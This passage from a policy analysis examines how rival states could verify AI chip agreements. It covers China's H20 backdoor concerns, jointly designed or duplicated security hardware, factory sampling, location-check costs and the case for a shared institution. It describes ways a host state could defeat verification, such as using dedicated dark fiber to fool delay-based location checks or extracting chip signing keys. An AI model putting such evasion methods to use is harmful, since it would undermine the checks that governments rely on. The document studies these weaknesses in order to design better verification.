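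Both tasks are harder when the chip was designed in one rival's territory. If the United States checks NVIDIA chips in China, the Chinese government has to worry that the American-designed chips might do more than report. If China checks NVIDIA chips in the United States, it has to consider that the chips could be designed to send false reports, and that reports could be forged with NVIDIA's keys.

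### The H20 dispute

The Chinese government has already raised the host's side of this problem with NVIDIA. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The US government had lifted a ban on selling the H20 to China about two weeks earlier. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it.

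*China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) translates the regulator's statement, which describes no specific flaw in the H20. In it, the regulator cites unnamed American experts as saying that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely is mature, and points to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. The Trump administration had also just published an AI plan that recommended exploring location checks to keep chips out of "countries of concern". The regulator was therefore treating a feature that Americans had proposed for verification as evidence of a possible backdoor.

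In China, a formal cybersecurity review can do much more damage than a summons, which is not normally a penalty. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed a review in May 2023, less than two months after the review began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains. Ten days before NVIDIA's summons, the Ministry of State Security warned the public that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems.

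NVIDIA denied the same day that its chips had backdoors. Its longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in off switch would help hackers, because anyone who found it could use it. The company's main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers found basic flaws in the design, and NVIDIA argues that users lost confidence simply because the government had access.

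This is a good argument against secret controls, but it doesn't much help a host that wants to certify a chip. In arms-control terms, the regulator had asked for certification, but NVIDIA gave it only a promise. NVIDIA mentions independent validation in general terms but doesn't offer to let Chinese experts examine the H20's design.

In its reply, NVIDIA accepts optional monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent, but objects to controls fixed in the hardware that the user cannot remove. This distinction could help an agreement, because attestation under a pairwise arrangement would meet the consent condition if the host state had agreed to it. However, NVIDIA's own practice has since become less voluntary. It now requires overseas cloud companies to use a location tool, which is still software but is hardly optional for a company that wants to keep buying chips.

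### Security fears and industrial policy

China's later treatment of American chips gives some idea of how much it really fears backdoors. A government that feared them would likely keep foreign chips out of its most sensitive work even if its own chips were worse, whereas one trying to build up its chipmakers would likely ration foreign chips according to how much domestic companies can supply.

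The first restrictions look like security policy. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. By November they had told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). The November order could serve either purpose.

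Rationing became more obvious in 2026. Early in the year Washington approved exports of the H200, a more powerful chip, but Beijing held back Chinese purchases. In July Beijing prepared to let selected companies buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the government probably wanted to ease a shortage of computing power for training while domestic chipmakers caught up.

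By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, though Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside mainland China to help domestic chipmakers, and that regulators would allow shipments to Hong Kong. This rule might keep chips built to spy off some mainland networks, but it wouldn't stop a remote off switch, which would work as well in Hong Kong as in Shanghai. It makes more sense as protection for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

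American policy gave Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced NVIDIA chips in overseas data centers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 NVIDIA budgets to domestic suppliers, and Tencent is considering moving as much as half, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). These companies seem to worry more about losing access to NVIDIA chips than about what the chips contain.

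The Chinese government probably does fear backdoors in American chips used for sensitive work, but accepts the risk in commercial data centers when it needs the computing power. This is only partly encouraging for verification, because an agreement would focus most on the advanced projects that governments consider sensitive. A better design could answer the security objection, but it would not stop China from replacing American chips with its own, so an agreement would also have to make Chinese chips acceptable to the United States.

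### Reviewing, rebuilding or duplicating the design

Aarne and Petrie describe three routes to a FlexHEG design that rivals could accept. The quickest is to review existing security hardware and modify it where necessary. They expect this to produce a "better-than-nothing" interim standard, but doubt that commercial designs would be good enough in the long run. Chipmakers hurry to release products before their competitors, their customers can rarely judge a chip's security, and they design mainly against attackers less capable than a hostile state. The security features may also be so closely integrated with a company's proprietary circuits that other manufacturers could not copy them.

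Reviewers can also miss a weakness that someone planted. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG generates the random numbers from which software makes secret keys. It uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Anyone who knows a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ* can work out the generator's next internal state from a short stretch of its output, and then predict every number that follows.

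Nobody can feasibly calculate *e* from *P* and *Q*, but whoever chose the points could have picked *e* first and kept it. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2007, soon after the standard appeared, and the US standards agency withdrew the generator in 2014. Although the whole design was public, a reviewer could confirm that a product followed the standard exactly and still not know whether somebody held *e*.

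Aarne and Petrie's second route, designing the hardware jointly, deals with this more directly. The partners would have to justify their design choices to one another, and any they couldn't justify would arouse suspicion. With Dual_EC_DRBG, for example, a rival's engineers could have insisted on deriving the two points from an agreed public formula, so that nobody could choose them to fit a secret number. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be most necessary for the tamper-proof enclosure, because physical defenses are a less established science than cryptography and harder to verify mathematically.

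Arms control offers little experience with joint design. MacArthur and colleagues say that one project, AVNG, partly demonstrated the approach, and that another explored some of the issues but was not a true joint development. They also assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed, but a state that joined only to delay its rival could argue over every component for years.

The third route needs less cooperation. Each bloc designs and manufactures its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and all data passes through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks down. An American processor with a hidden flaw could not send out a false result unless the Chinese one produced the same result. Both blocs must still trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They leave the details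 of connecting the processors to later work.

Arms-control researchers have considered dividing a single instrument in a similar way. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a detector in which the host supplies the hardware that handles sensitive measurements and the inspectors supply its firmware. Each side also provides its own hardware to receive the non-sensitive result.

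The American and Chinese blocs could also design and make the protective enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each bloc a strong motive to ensure the other could not open them. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs swap guarantee processors in this way, because a deliberate flaw in the processor might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

Duplication works best with two blocs because every bloc that distrusts all the others needs its own processor. Aarne and Petrie illustrate the cost with an increase in overhead from 5% to 10%. If an AI chip cost $30,000, one set of security hardware would add $1,500 and two sets would add $3,000, so the second set would raise the total price by just under 5%. These percentages are examples, not estimates from a working design, and they rest on the hope that security hardware will be cheap compared with the chip it protects.

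If each bloc added 5% of the chip's price, five blocs would add 25%, and 22 states that all distrusted one another would add 110%, more than the price of the chip itself. The device would also be less reliable, because a fault in any processor could lock it. If each processor had a 1% chance of failing in a year, a device with two processors would have about a 2% chance of locking that year, and a device with 22 would have about a 20% chance.

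A state outside both blocs can rely on the duplicated design if it believes the two blocs will not collude. It needs no processor of its own, so the hardware costs the same whether one such state joins or twenty. A state that insisted on a third processor would cost much more to add, because chips already in use have no room for it.

Aarne and Petrie think reviewers could check existing firmware and the logical design of a guarantee processor fairly well, so rivals might reuse those and work jointly only on the enclosure.

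### From an open design to a finished chip

Some of the parts that rivals might reuse have open designs, including OpenTitan, a security chip, and Caliptra, a security block that manufacturers can build into a larger chip such as a GPU. Engineers in any country can study these designs, and any chipmaker can copy them without separating them from NVIDIA's or Huawei's proprietary circuits. Aarne and Petrie consider such projects promising but short of money, which governments or philanthropists could easily provide.

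A verifier with the complete plans for an open design such as OpenTitan still has to find out whether the chip in the rack matches them. An auditor can match software to its source code by comparing hashes, but no equivalent check exists for a chip's circuits.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no current inspection technique can confirm that a complex digital chip, with millions of transistors about 50 nanometers across, contains no undeclared circuits. NVIDIA's H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors. Gloria Z likewise calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using confidential computing for AI governance.

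Kowitt and colleagues built a neutron-counting circuit for warhead checks without any digital electronics. It uses about 500 ordinary components, each around a centimeter across, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. Sensitive signals pass through only 15 of them. They warn that someone could still substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping. Verifiers might use equally simple circuits to meter a data center's electricity, but a circuit of 500 components could not examine the data going into an AI chip.

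Aarne and Petrie propose monitoring the factory, since nobody can fully inspect the finished chip. An international body, the major member states, or both could do the monitoring. Where feasible, the factory's machines would make only the approved design unless a representative unlocked them. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to testing sites at random. There would be security cameras, and each major bloc would keep at least one person on site at all times.

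The finished devices would travel in tamper-evident packaging, and every customer would receive a random mixture, so a state that had sabotaged one batch could not arrange to buy it. Aarne and Petrie also propose publishing the whole procedure and paying outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it. Secrecy would add little protection because the most dangerous attackers are the member states, which would know the procedure anyway.

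Testers would also examine a small random sample in detail, perhaps one device in 1,000. They would check how it behaved and whether it disabled itself when someone tampered with it, and compare images of the circuits with the approved design. Suppose that an attacker slips 1,000 altered devices into production. Each has a 99.9% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that the testers pick at least one is:

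1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance that the testers pick none. That chance is about 37%.

The 63% also assumes that testers recognize every altered device they pick. The table shows what happens if they recognize only half:

| Altered devices | Chance of detection if testers recognize all | If they recognize half |
|---|---|---|
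| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 99% |

Sampling is therefore much better at catching large-scale cheating than small-scale. Training a forbidden model on altered devices would take a great many of them, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might take only one, which this sample would almost certainly miss. They also suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If testers imaged one in ten, and only an image could reveal the alteration, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices would drop from 63% to about 10%.

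A new partner could make the sampling more effective. If a second state tested its own random sample of one in 1,000, the combined chance of picking at least one of the 1,000 altered devices would rise to about 86%. Neither state would have to trust the other's laboratory, provided that any state that found an alteration could prove it to the rest. Testing the self-disablement mechanism ruins the device, so 22 separate samples would use up about 2.2% of the factory's output.

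These precautions cover a device until it reaches the customer. After that, the host has physical access to it, and researchers with such access have broken commercial attestation. Even with good factory oversight, inspectors would therefore still need to look for signs of tampering in the data center.

### Rivals, allies and states without chipmakers

Rival powers could not rely on today's hardware to verify an important promise. An American verifier reading reports from NVIDIA chips in China might trust the design, but would not know what Chinese technicians had done to the chips. A Chinese verifier reading reports from American data centers would have reason to doubt both the design and the handling. An exchange of reports would therefore give the Americans better evidence than it gave the Chinese. Duplicated processors from a jointly supervised factory might correct this imbalance, but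 nobody has built them. Until someone does, neither power could treat a valid report as proof, though a failed one could still be a reason to send inspectors.

An American ally is in a much better position than a rival state. If the ally's government already does sensitive work on American chips, accepting attestation reports from them adds little risk. The ally could join an arrangement with the United States using existing hardware, and two American allies could check each other in the same way.

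States without chip industries cannot build their own processors, and most would struggle to examine anyone else's. With today's hardware, they have to choose a supplier and accept its government's influence. They also have less bargaining power than China, which can threaten to buy from Huawei and has a large enough market for the threat to matter. Duplicated hardware would help these states most, because trusting the United States and China not to conspire is easier than trusting either alone. The two powers would pay to develop it to check each other, and later partners could use the same devices.

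## Estimating the cost of the next partner

The cost of adding a partner depends on how much of the work members do only once and how much they repeat for each new state or pair of states. Even when a new partner can use hardware that others have already paid to develop, someone still has to register the partner's chips, visit its data centers and investigate the alarms that automated checks raise.

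### What makes each cost grow

| Cost | Members pay it for each | Examples | Effect of attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* | System | Hardware design, verifier software, shared landmark servers | Raises it |
| *V* | Supplier | Design review, acceptance of a root key | Raises it |
| *H* | Host state | Registration of chips, remaining inspections | Lowers it by replacing some routine visits |
| *P* | Pair of states | Negotiation, acceptance policy, alarms, disputes | Makes routine checking cheaper but adds false alarms |

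With *s* suppliers, *h* host states and *p* pairs, the total cost is:

*C* = *F* + *sV* + *hH* + *pP*

*V*, *H* and *P* are averages, because the United States and China would spend far more on checking each other than two states with a few thousand chips each would. When a full mesh grows from 11 members to 22, the number of hosts doubles, but the number of pairs rises from 55 to 231. *F* stays about the same.

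Adding one more member costs *H* + *kP*, where *k* is the number of new arrangements, plus *V* if the member brings its own chip supplier. This cost doesn't include *F*, which is the best argument for expecting hardware to make partners cheap. For example, the $30 million research program that Ammann and Dalrymple propose would cost $30 million per pair if only one pair used the results, but about $130,000 per pair if 231 did. However, a falling average doesn't reduce *H* or *P*. A government could truthfully report that the average cost per pair had dropped by 99% even if adding the next pair cost as much as adding the last one.

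The formula also assumes that members share their findings. If they don't, each pair needs two inspection programs, one in each direction, and the cost of a pair rises from *P* to *P* + 2*H*. Supplier reviews multiply in the same way when every state insists on doing its own. If members distrust each other, inspection and review costs can therefore grow with the number of pairs instead of the number of members.

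Nuclear arms control has had both kinds of cost. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes an international network of about 300 sensor stations that detect the sound of nuclear tests and sample the air for particles from them. The stations monitor for tests by any state, so the network doesn't need to double when membership does. By contrast, some limits on warheads and missiles required the United States and Russia to declare their weapons and inspect each other's sites. Many states could share landmark servers, as they do the sensor stations, but the servers only work if the host lets its chips reply.

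### Published estimates for location checks

Location checking has the most useful published cost estimates of any part of the system. The IAPS survey *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated in 2024 that a delay-based system using only software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. IAPS intended the system only to show that chips had not gone to a restricted country, and suggested that chip designers start with the chips most at risk of smuggling.

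Transformer gives a similar figure for the firmware update alone, which is a smaller job than running a network of servers. The chip's side of the work does look cheap. NVIDIA's chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so the company would only have to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

The servers are harder to fit into the budget. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) cites an estimate of 39 to 500 landmarks from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Over five years, $1 million would provide about $5,100 a year for each of 39 servers, but only $400 a year for each of 500. Four hundred dollars might rent a small server, but it would leave nothing for staff to calibrate the network and investigate odd readings. The IAPS estimate is therefore more believable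 for a small network than for a global one. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, 22 states sharing it would pay about $455,000 each, which is very little for a government.

CSET's own study, *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, is more guarded and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It says a location method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), lists the five categories the study considered: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks, a geolocation method, met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

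The researchers then compared the two methods that passed in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, ping-based checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. CSET also expects ping-based checks to scale better as companies deploy more chips. A landmark can time another chip for almost nothing, whereas an inspector has to travel to every new site.

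This is good evidence for using automated checks first, although the 10 million scenarios all come from one model and so are not independent tests. The simulation also measures success by the number of diverted chips found. Inspectors in a verification agreement would have other jobs, such as looking for undeclared racks or for signs that someone had opened a chip to extract its key. Inspections could therefore do worse in CSET's comparison and still be essential to an agreement, and CSET wants physical inspections to follow up leads from ping-based checks.

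CSET also recommends a centralized system. A single entity would know where each chip should be and report any that were elsewhere, and a certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Rivals in a full mesh might not accept this, and separate networks would multiply the landmark part of *F*.

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, reaches a similar conclusion about cost. She would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports because they are effective but take a lot of labor. Delay-based checks could run routinely, and an anomaly would trigger a video or on-site inspection. Video is cheaper than travel, but the owner could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI.

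The people who follow up such leads can cost much more than the system that produces them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does that work. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar thinks even that would still leave the agency short of resources. BIS controls many goods besides AI chips, so its budget is only loosely comparable to the $1 million IAPS estimate.

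Export controls could still save a future agreement some money. Avellar expects them to test mechanisms that an agreement could reuse, so part of *F* would be paid before anyone signed. NVIDIA's free Fleet Intelligence tool might cover some of this cost, but according to Voltgrid News, the attestation it relies on works only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A host with many older chips would need another way to check them, which would increase *H*.

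### Why a rival state would cost more to check

All these location estimates come from work on smuggling, where a system can be worth its price even if it misses many chips. Avellar argues that a mechanism is useful as long as it makes evasion more expensive. Export officials might be satisfied with ping-based checks that found two-thirds of diverted chips. But a state that had stopped its own training runs on the understanding that its rival would do the same could not accept missing the other third so easily.

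A state can also attack the system in ways that most smugglers can't, for example by extracting a chip's signing key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware rather than by a key, and their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. If the method works at scale, it would protect against a stolen key, but someone would have to record every chip's fingerprint, which is a new cost for each host.

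The host could also cheat with "dark fiber", cable that carries no other traffic. The IAPS survey points out that replies over it arrive sooner than a verifier would expect from ordinary traffic. Suppose the verifier's calibrated limit is 70 km per millisecond of round-trip time, as in the earlier border example. A chip 280 km away on a straight, dedicated fiber could reply in 2.8 ms, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that it was within 196 km. The limit based on the speed of light would be 280 km, which is still correct. A verifier that expected this trick would have to rely on the looser limit and pay for more landmarks close to the host's data centers.

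Protecting the chips is likely to cost more than adding landmarks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for anti-tamper techniques that may have to withstand attacks by states, and treats their cost and effect on operations as open questions. IAPS priced a software system, so its estimate excludes new enclosures, factory monitoring and inspectors to check for broken seals.

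Gaining access also adds to the cost. NVIDIA can make location checks a condition of sale, but a verifier has no such power over a rival that makes its own chips. Even for American chips, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes verifying how buyers in China intend to use them as structurally very difficult. Owners can move chips after import, and shell companies can hide who benefits. An agreement could give inspectors rights that export officials lack, but negotiators would have to win those rights. They would probably also have to grant the same rights in return, which would add the cost of inspections in the other direction, an expense that an exporter checking its customers doesn't have.

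The unsigned memo *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes a system that does not cover chips a restricted country makes for itself or cloud computing it rents in permitted countries. Export officials can reasonably handle those problems separately. But in an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese-made chips would be a large part of what the American verifier had to check.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that cost estimates also leave out the damage a tracking system could do to security. It argues that attackers could exploit a new communication path into the protected part of a chip, or flood the landmark servers with traffic. Having a CPU handle the connection, as in the memo's design, reduces the first danger, but new firmware can still have flaws. According to R Street, signing replies in software is cheapest and least secure, while signing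 in hardware is safest but can't help with chips already in use. CSET chose firmware as a compromise between the two. Rivals might reject that compromise and pay for new hardware.

Checking a cooperative state could cost less than catching smugglers, because the state would declare its chips, open its firewalls and help to explain strange readings. The export-control figures may be a fair guide to the cost of location checks for an American ally that uses recent NVIDIA chips, but they are closer to a minimum for a rival.

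### An illustrative network of 22 states

No published figure covers the whole formula, so this example compares the network shapes in invented units. Suppose each link costs one unit, whether it joins two states or joins a state to a shared body. The full mesh then costs 231 units, and the shared body costs 22 plus overhead, such as offices and administrative staff. The shared body therefore saves 209 units before overhead.

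If automation removes a fraction *a* of the cost of every link, the saving shrinks to 209(1 − *a*). The institution lowers the total cost only if its overhead is below that amount.

| Automation removes | Full mesh | Shared body, before overhead | Most overhead the saving can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 231 | 22 | 209 |
| 70% | 69.3 | 6.6 | 62.7 |
| 90% | 23.1 | 2.2 | 20.9 |

With an overhead of 30 units, the shared body would be cheaper after a 70% reduction but not after a 90% one. The two options cost the same at a reduction of about 86%. Whether automation gets that far depends mostly on how much of the work computers can't do. If negotiation and disputes make up 30% of the cost of a link, even free and perfect attestation reports can't remove more than 70% of it.

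Automation also only postpones the point at which a shared body saves money. In a group of *n* states, a shared body replaces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links with *n*, saving *n*(*n* − 3)/2 links. With the same overhead of 30 units and no automation, it becomes cheaper at 10 members. Cutting link costs by 90% raises that threshold to 27 members, and cutting them by 99% raises it to 79. Because the number of links saved grows roughly with the square of membership, making links ten times cheaper lets the mesh grow only about three times larger before a shared body becomes cheaper. Few states have large numbers of AI chips, so agreements may stay small enough for the mesh to remain the cheaper option.

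The result also depends on comparing the inspectorate with a full mesh. A hub-and-spoke network with two powers as hubs needs only 41 links for 22 states, so an inspectorate would save 19 units before automation and 1.9 after a 90% reduction. An inspectorate would be very hard to justify on cost alone to states willing to rely on two powers.

Now suppose a 23rd state joins. After a 90% reduction, its links cost 2.2 units in the mesh, 0.2 in the hub-and-spoke network and 0.1 with the shared body, and the differences look trivial. But the newcomer's chips also need registering and its data centers need inspecting. If one inspection program costs five units, the totals are:

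| Network | New links | Total if members share one inspection program | Total if every partner runs its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 22 | 7.2 | 222.2 |
| Hub-and-spoke, two powers | 2 | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Shared body | 1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The last column counts inspections in both directions, so the mesh needs 44 programs and the hub-and-spoke network needs four. The shared body needs one in either case, because its own staff do the inspecting. The ratio of 44 to four to one does not depend on the arbitrary figure of five units. In this example, whether members accept a joint inspection team matters far more than whether automation removes 70% or 90% of the cost of a link.

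### When alarms become the main cost

Automated checks also create work. The memo's calibration curve covers only about 95% of the measurements between landmarks, so a chip at its declared location will sometimes appear to be elsewhere. Software can flag the chip, but a person may have to examine the network path, call the internet provider and ask the host for an explanation.

If two states each have 100,000 chips and check all of each other's chips once a week, each state makes 5.2 million checks a year. If one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm, and each false alarm takes the verifier two hours to resolve, each state has 5,200 false alarms a year and spends 10,400 hours resolving them. At 2,000 hours a year per person, that requires about five full-time staff on each side.

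Suppose further that this link took 20 staff before automation, and that automation replaces all but two of them, who negotiate, update the acceptance policy and handle disputes. With no false alarms, that is a 90% reduction. The last column shows what happens to the shared body's saving in the 22-state example if every link has the same false-alarm rate and staffing:

| False alarms | Alarms a year in each direction | Alarm staff for the pair | Reduction in link cost | Saving from a shared body, before overhead |
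|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90% | 20.9 units |
| 1 in 100,000 | 52 | 0.1 | 89% | 22.0 units |
| 1 in 10,000 | 520 | 1.0 | 85% | 31.8 units |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,200 | 10.4 | 38% | 129.6 units |

False alarms hardly matter at a rate of one in 100,000 checks, but at one in 1,000, the staff who handle them make up 84% of the people still working on the link. At that higher rate, a shared body with an overhead of 30 units saves a great deal of money. Even with the same chips and the same agreement, which arrangement is cheaper can therefore depend on the false-alarm rate, which nobody has measured between rival states.

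The table counts only the verifier's time. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that American tracking proposals would make legitimate companies spend time and money reporting false positives. Hosts in an agreement would have the same burden. If the host spent as long on each alarm as the verifier did, the pair would need about 21 alarm staff at the highest rate in the table. With the two negotiators, they would need about 23 people, three more than before automation.

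Some alarms would also lead to visits. If one in 100 did, a host would receive 52 visits a year from each partner at the highest rate. In a full mesh of 22, the host's 21 partners would make 1,092 visits a year, or about three a day, all prompted by false alarms.

Verifiers can reduce these numbers by repeating suspicious measurements before they flag a chip, as the memo recommends. If each reading had a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, three wrong readings in a row would occur once in 8,000 tries and four in a row once in 160,000. But a badly routed cable causes the same error every day, so repetition helps much less with lasting faults than with brief congestion.

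Lasting faults usually affect a whole building, which lets the verifier group the alarms. If 10,000 chips in one data center all appear to move on the same morning, a sensible verifier opens one investigation instead of 10,000. Grouping alarms could save more labor than improving the measurements. However, a dishonest host could remove a few chips during a fault, and the verifier could mistake their alarms for part of it. The verifier would have to check the individual chips again after the repair, and a host that wanted more time could delay repairing the cable.

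## Choosing between more pairwise deals and a shared institution

Comparing costs can settle the choice between pairwise deals and a shared institution only if states create such institutions mainly to save money on verification. That condition is premise 3 of the argument that cheap attestation makes institutions unnecessary. Decades of political science research on why states create institutions provide only limited support for it.

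### Why states create institutions

Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), asks why self-interested governments set up international regimes, meaning agreed principles, rules and procedures for an area such as trade. He starts from a theorem by the economist Ronald Coase and illustrates it with a factory whose soot dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory can stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, which leaves both better off. But the theorem assumes clear legal liability, perfect information and free bargaining, and world politics has none of these. Keohane argues that governments create regimes to get closer to those conditions.

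One benefit of a regime is that once governments have settled the basic rules and have a regular place to meet, they can deal with each further issue more easily. Keohane is writing about adding issues, whereas the claim about attestation is that it makes adding partners easier. Two states that already check each other's training runs could add a rule about model security fairly easily, but it doesn't follow that they could easily add a third state.

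Keohane considers information more important than these savings. He compares governments with people buying used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a low price for both, so owners of good cars don't sell. A government may likewise turn down a good agreement because its partner knows more than it does. Attestation would reduce that problem, since each side could see some of what the other's chips were doing. But governments also want to know whether a partner will respect the spirit of an agreement and keep to it when circumstances change, which attestation can't show. Keohane also values secretariats that give every member unbiased information on roughly equal terms. Partners that each collected their own evidence, with very different intelligence services, would have neither unbiased information nor equal access to it.

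Keohane warns that when bargaining is very easy and involves more than two parties, coalitions may never settle. Suppose any two of three states can share 12 units of benefit by making a deal that excludes the third. A and B agree to take six each. C then offers A seven and keeps five. B, now left with nothing, offers C six, which gives A a reason to make a new offer. Ordinary checking should avoid this problem because a state can check two partners at once, but exclusive deals over scarce chips might not.

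Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), make more specific predictions. They count even a bilateral treaty as an institution, and they use "centralization" for giving a task to a single entity, which is what a shared body involves. They expect centralization to increase with four things, and cheap attestation would clearly reduce only one of them:

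| Centralization increases with | Likely effect of cheap attestation |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about what other states are doing | Lower for chips that report, much the same for hidden chips |
| Uncertainty about the world, such as how much computing a dangerous model needs | None |
| The number of states involved | Higher, if cheap checking attracts more members |
| The incentive to cheat | Little, because a forbidden model is worth as much as before |

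The theory doesn't assign weights to these factors, but it suggests that when many states are involved, even a little uncertainty makes cooperation without a central body much more fragile. An agreement that grew from three members to 22 might therefore need a shared body more than before, even if each pair had become better at checking each other.

The evidence for these predictions is encouraging but thin. *Rational Design*, the concluding article of the same project (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001), compares the results of eight case studies. Both studies that examined the effect of numbers supported the prediction, as did two of the three that examined uncertainty about behavior. The contributors focused on the predictions most relevant to their cases, and none of the cases involved automated checks on AI.

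Premise 3 is partly right but too strong. Koremenos and colleagues agree that a central organization can save money by replacing many separate negotiations and preventing members from duplicating each other's work. But attestation reduces only some of these costs, and most of the other reasons for an institution remain.

### The tasks left after automation

Even with excellent attestation, at least six jobs would remain. The table compares how well separate pairs, a technical consortium and a treaty body could do them. A technical consortium here means a standards group of engineers from companies and governments, with no power over its members.

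| Task | Separate pairs | Technical consortium | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Workable for a few states | Well suited to report formats, less so to deciding which chips to regulate | Able to do both, but slowly |
| Registry of chips | Workable until chips move between hosts | Can run the database, but can't make states report | Can require reports and inspect |
| Key management | Possible with vendor keys or one key per partner | Can publish public keys and revocation lists | Can also let states control a key jointly |
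| Impartial findings | Not possible, since each verifier is a party | Possible on narrow technical questions | Possible if rivals accept its staff |
| Disputes | Negotiation, or a panel chosen for the case | Expert advice | A standing panel |
| Equal treatment of weak states | Unlikely | Depends on fees and who may join | Depends on voting rules |

Setting technical standards is the easiest task to share. Koremenos and colleagues point out that states have little reason to cheat on a technical standard, because everyone benefits when others use it. They also note that private groups already set some international standards, such as those for accounting. Deciding which chips an agreement covers is harder to leave to engineers. A threshold that includes one country's best chip and excludes another's would affect the balance between them, so governments would want to negotiate it themselves.

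A registry is harder to run through pairwise deals when hosts trade with each other. Suppose state A ships 500 chips to state B and only 480 arrive. Both states' records are correct, so a verifier that sees only one set has no reason to suspect anything. Somebody has to compare the two. The International Coffee Organization has done similar work by collecting importing countries' reports of shipments from exporting countries. In a full mesh, all 20 other members would have both sets of records, but each would have to compare them itself or trust another member to do it.

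Impartial findings matter more as the number of verifiers grows. Suppose that a fault at an honest host's data center leaves confusing evidence, and that each verifier has a 5% chance of mistaking it for cheating. If the verifiers make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them accuses the host is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one false accusation is 5% with one verifier, about 10% with two, and 66% with 21. Verifiers looking at the same evidence would often make the same mistake, which would lower the last figure, though a hostile verifier might make a false accusation on purpose. Cheap attestation can therefore increase the number of disputes by letting more states act as judges.

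A shared body could help by deciding which accusation to believe. Koremenos and colleagues argue that centralized information helps states tell a deliberate violation from an excusable one. It also helps onlookers tell retaliation from a new violation. The body would not need the power to punish anyone. At the World Trade Organization, for example, a panel decides whether a country has broken the rules, and the injured country then carries out any retaliation within set limits.

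Weak states have the most to gain from such a body, but they can't count on equal treatment. A state without spy satellites would at least get findings from someone other than a great power. But large economies have more votes than small ones at the International Monetary Fund, and five states have vetoes on the UN Security Council. The powers that own most of the chips would probably ask for similar advantages.

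### What pairs do better

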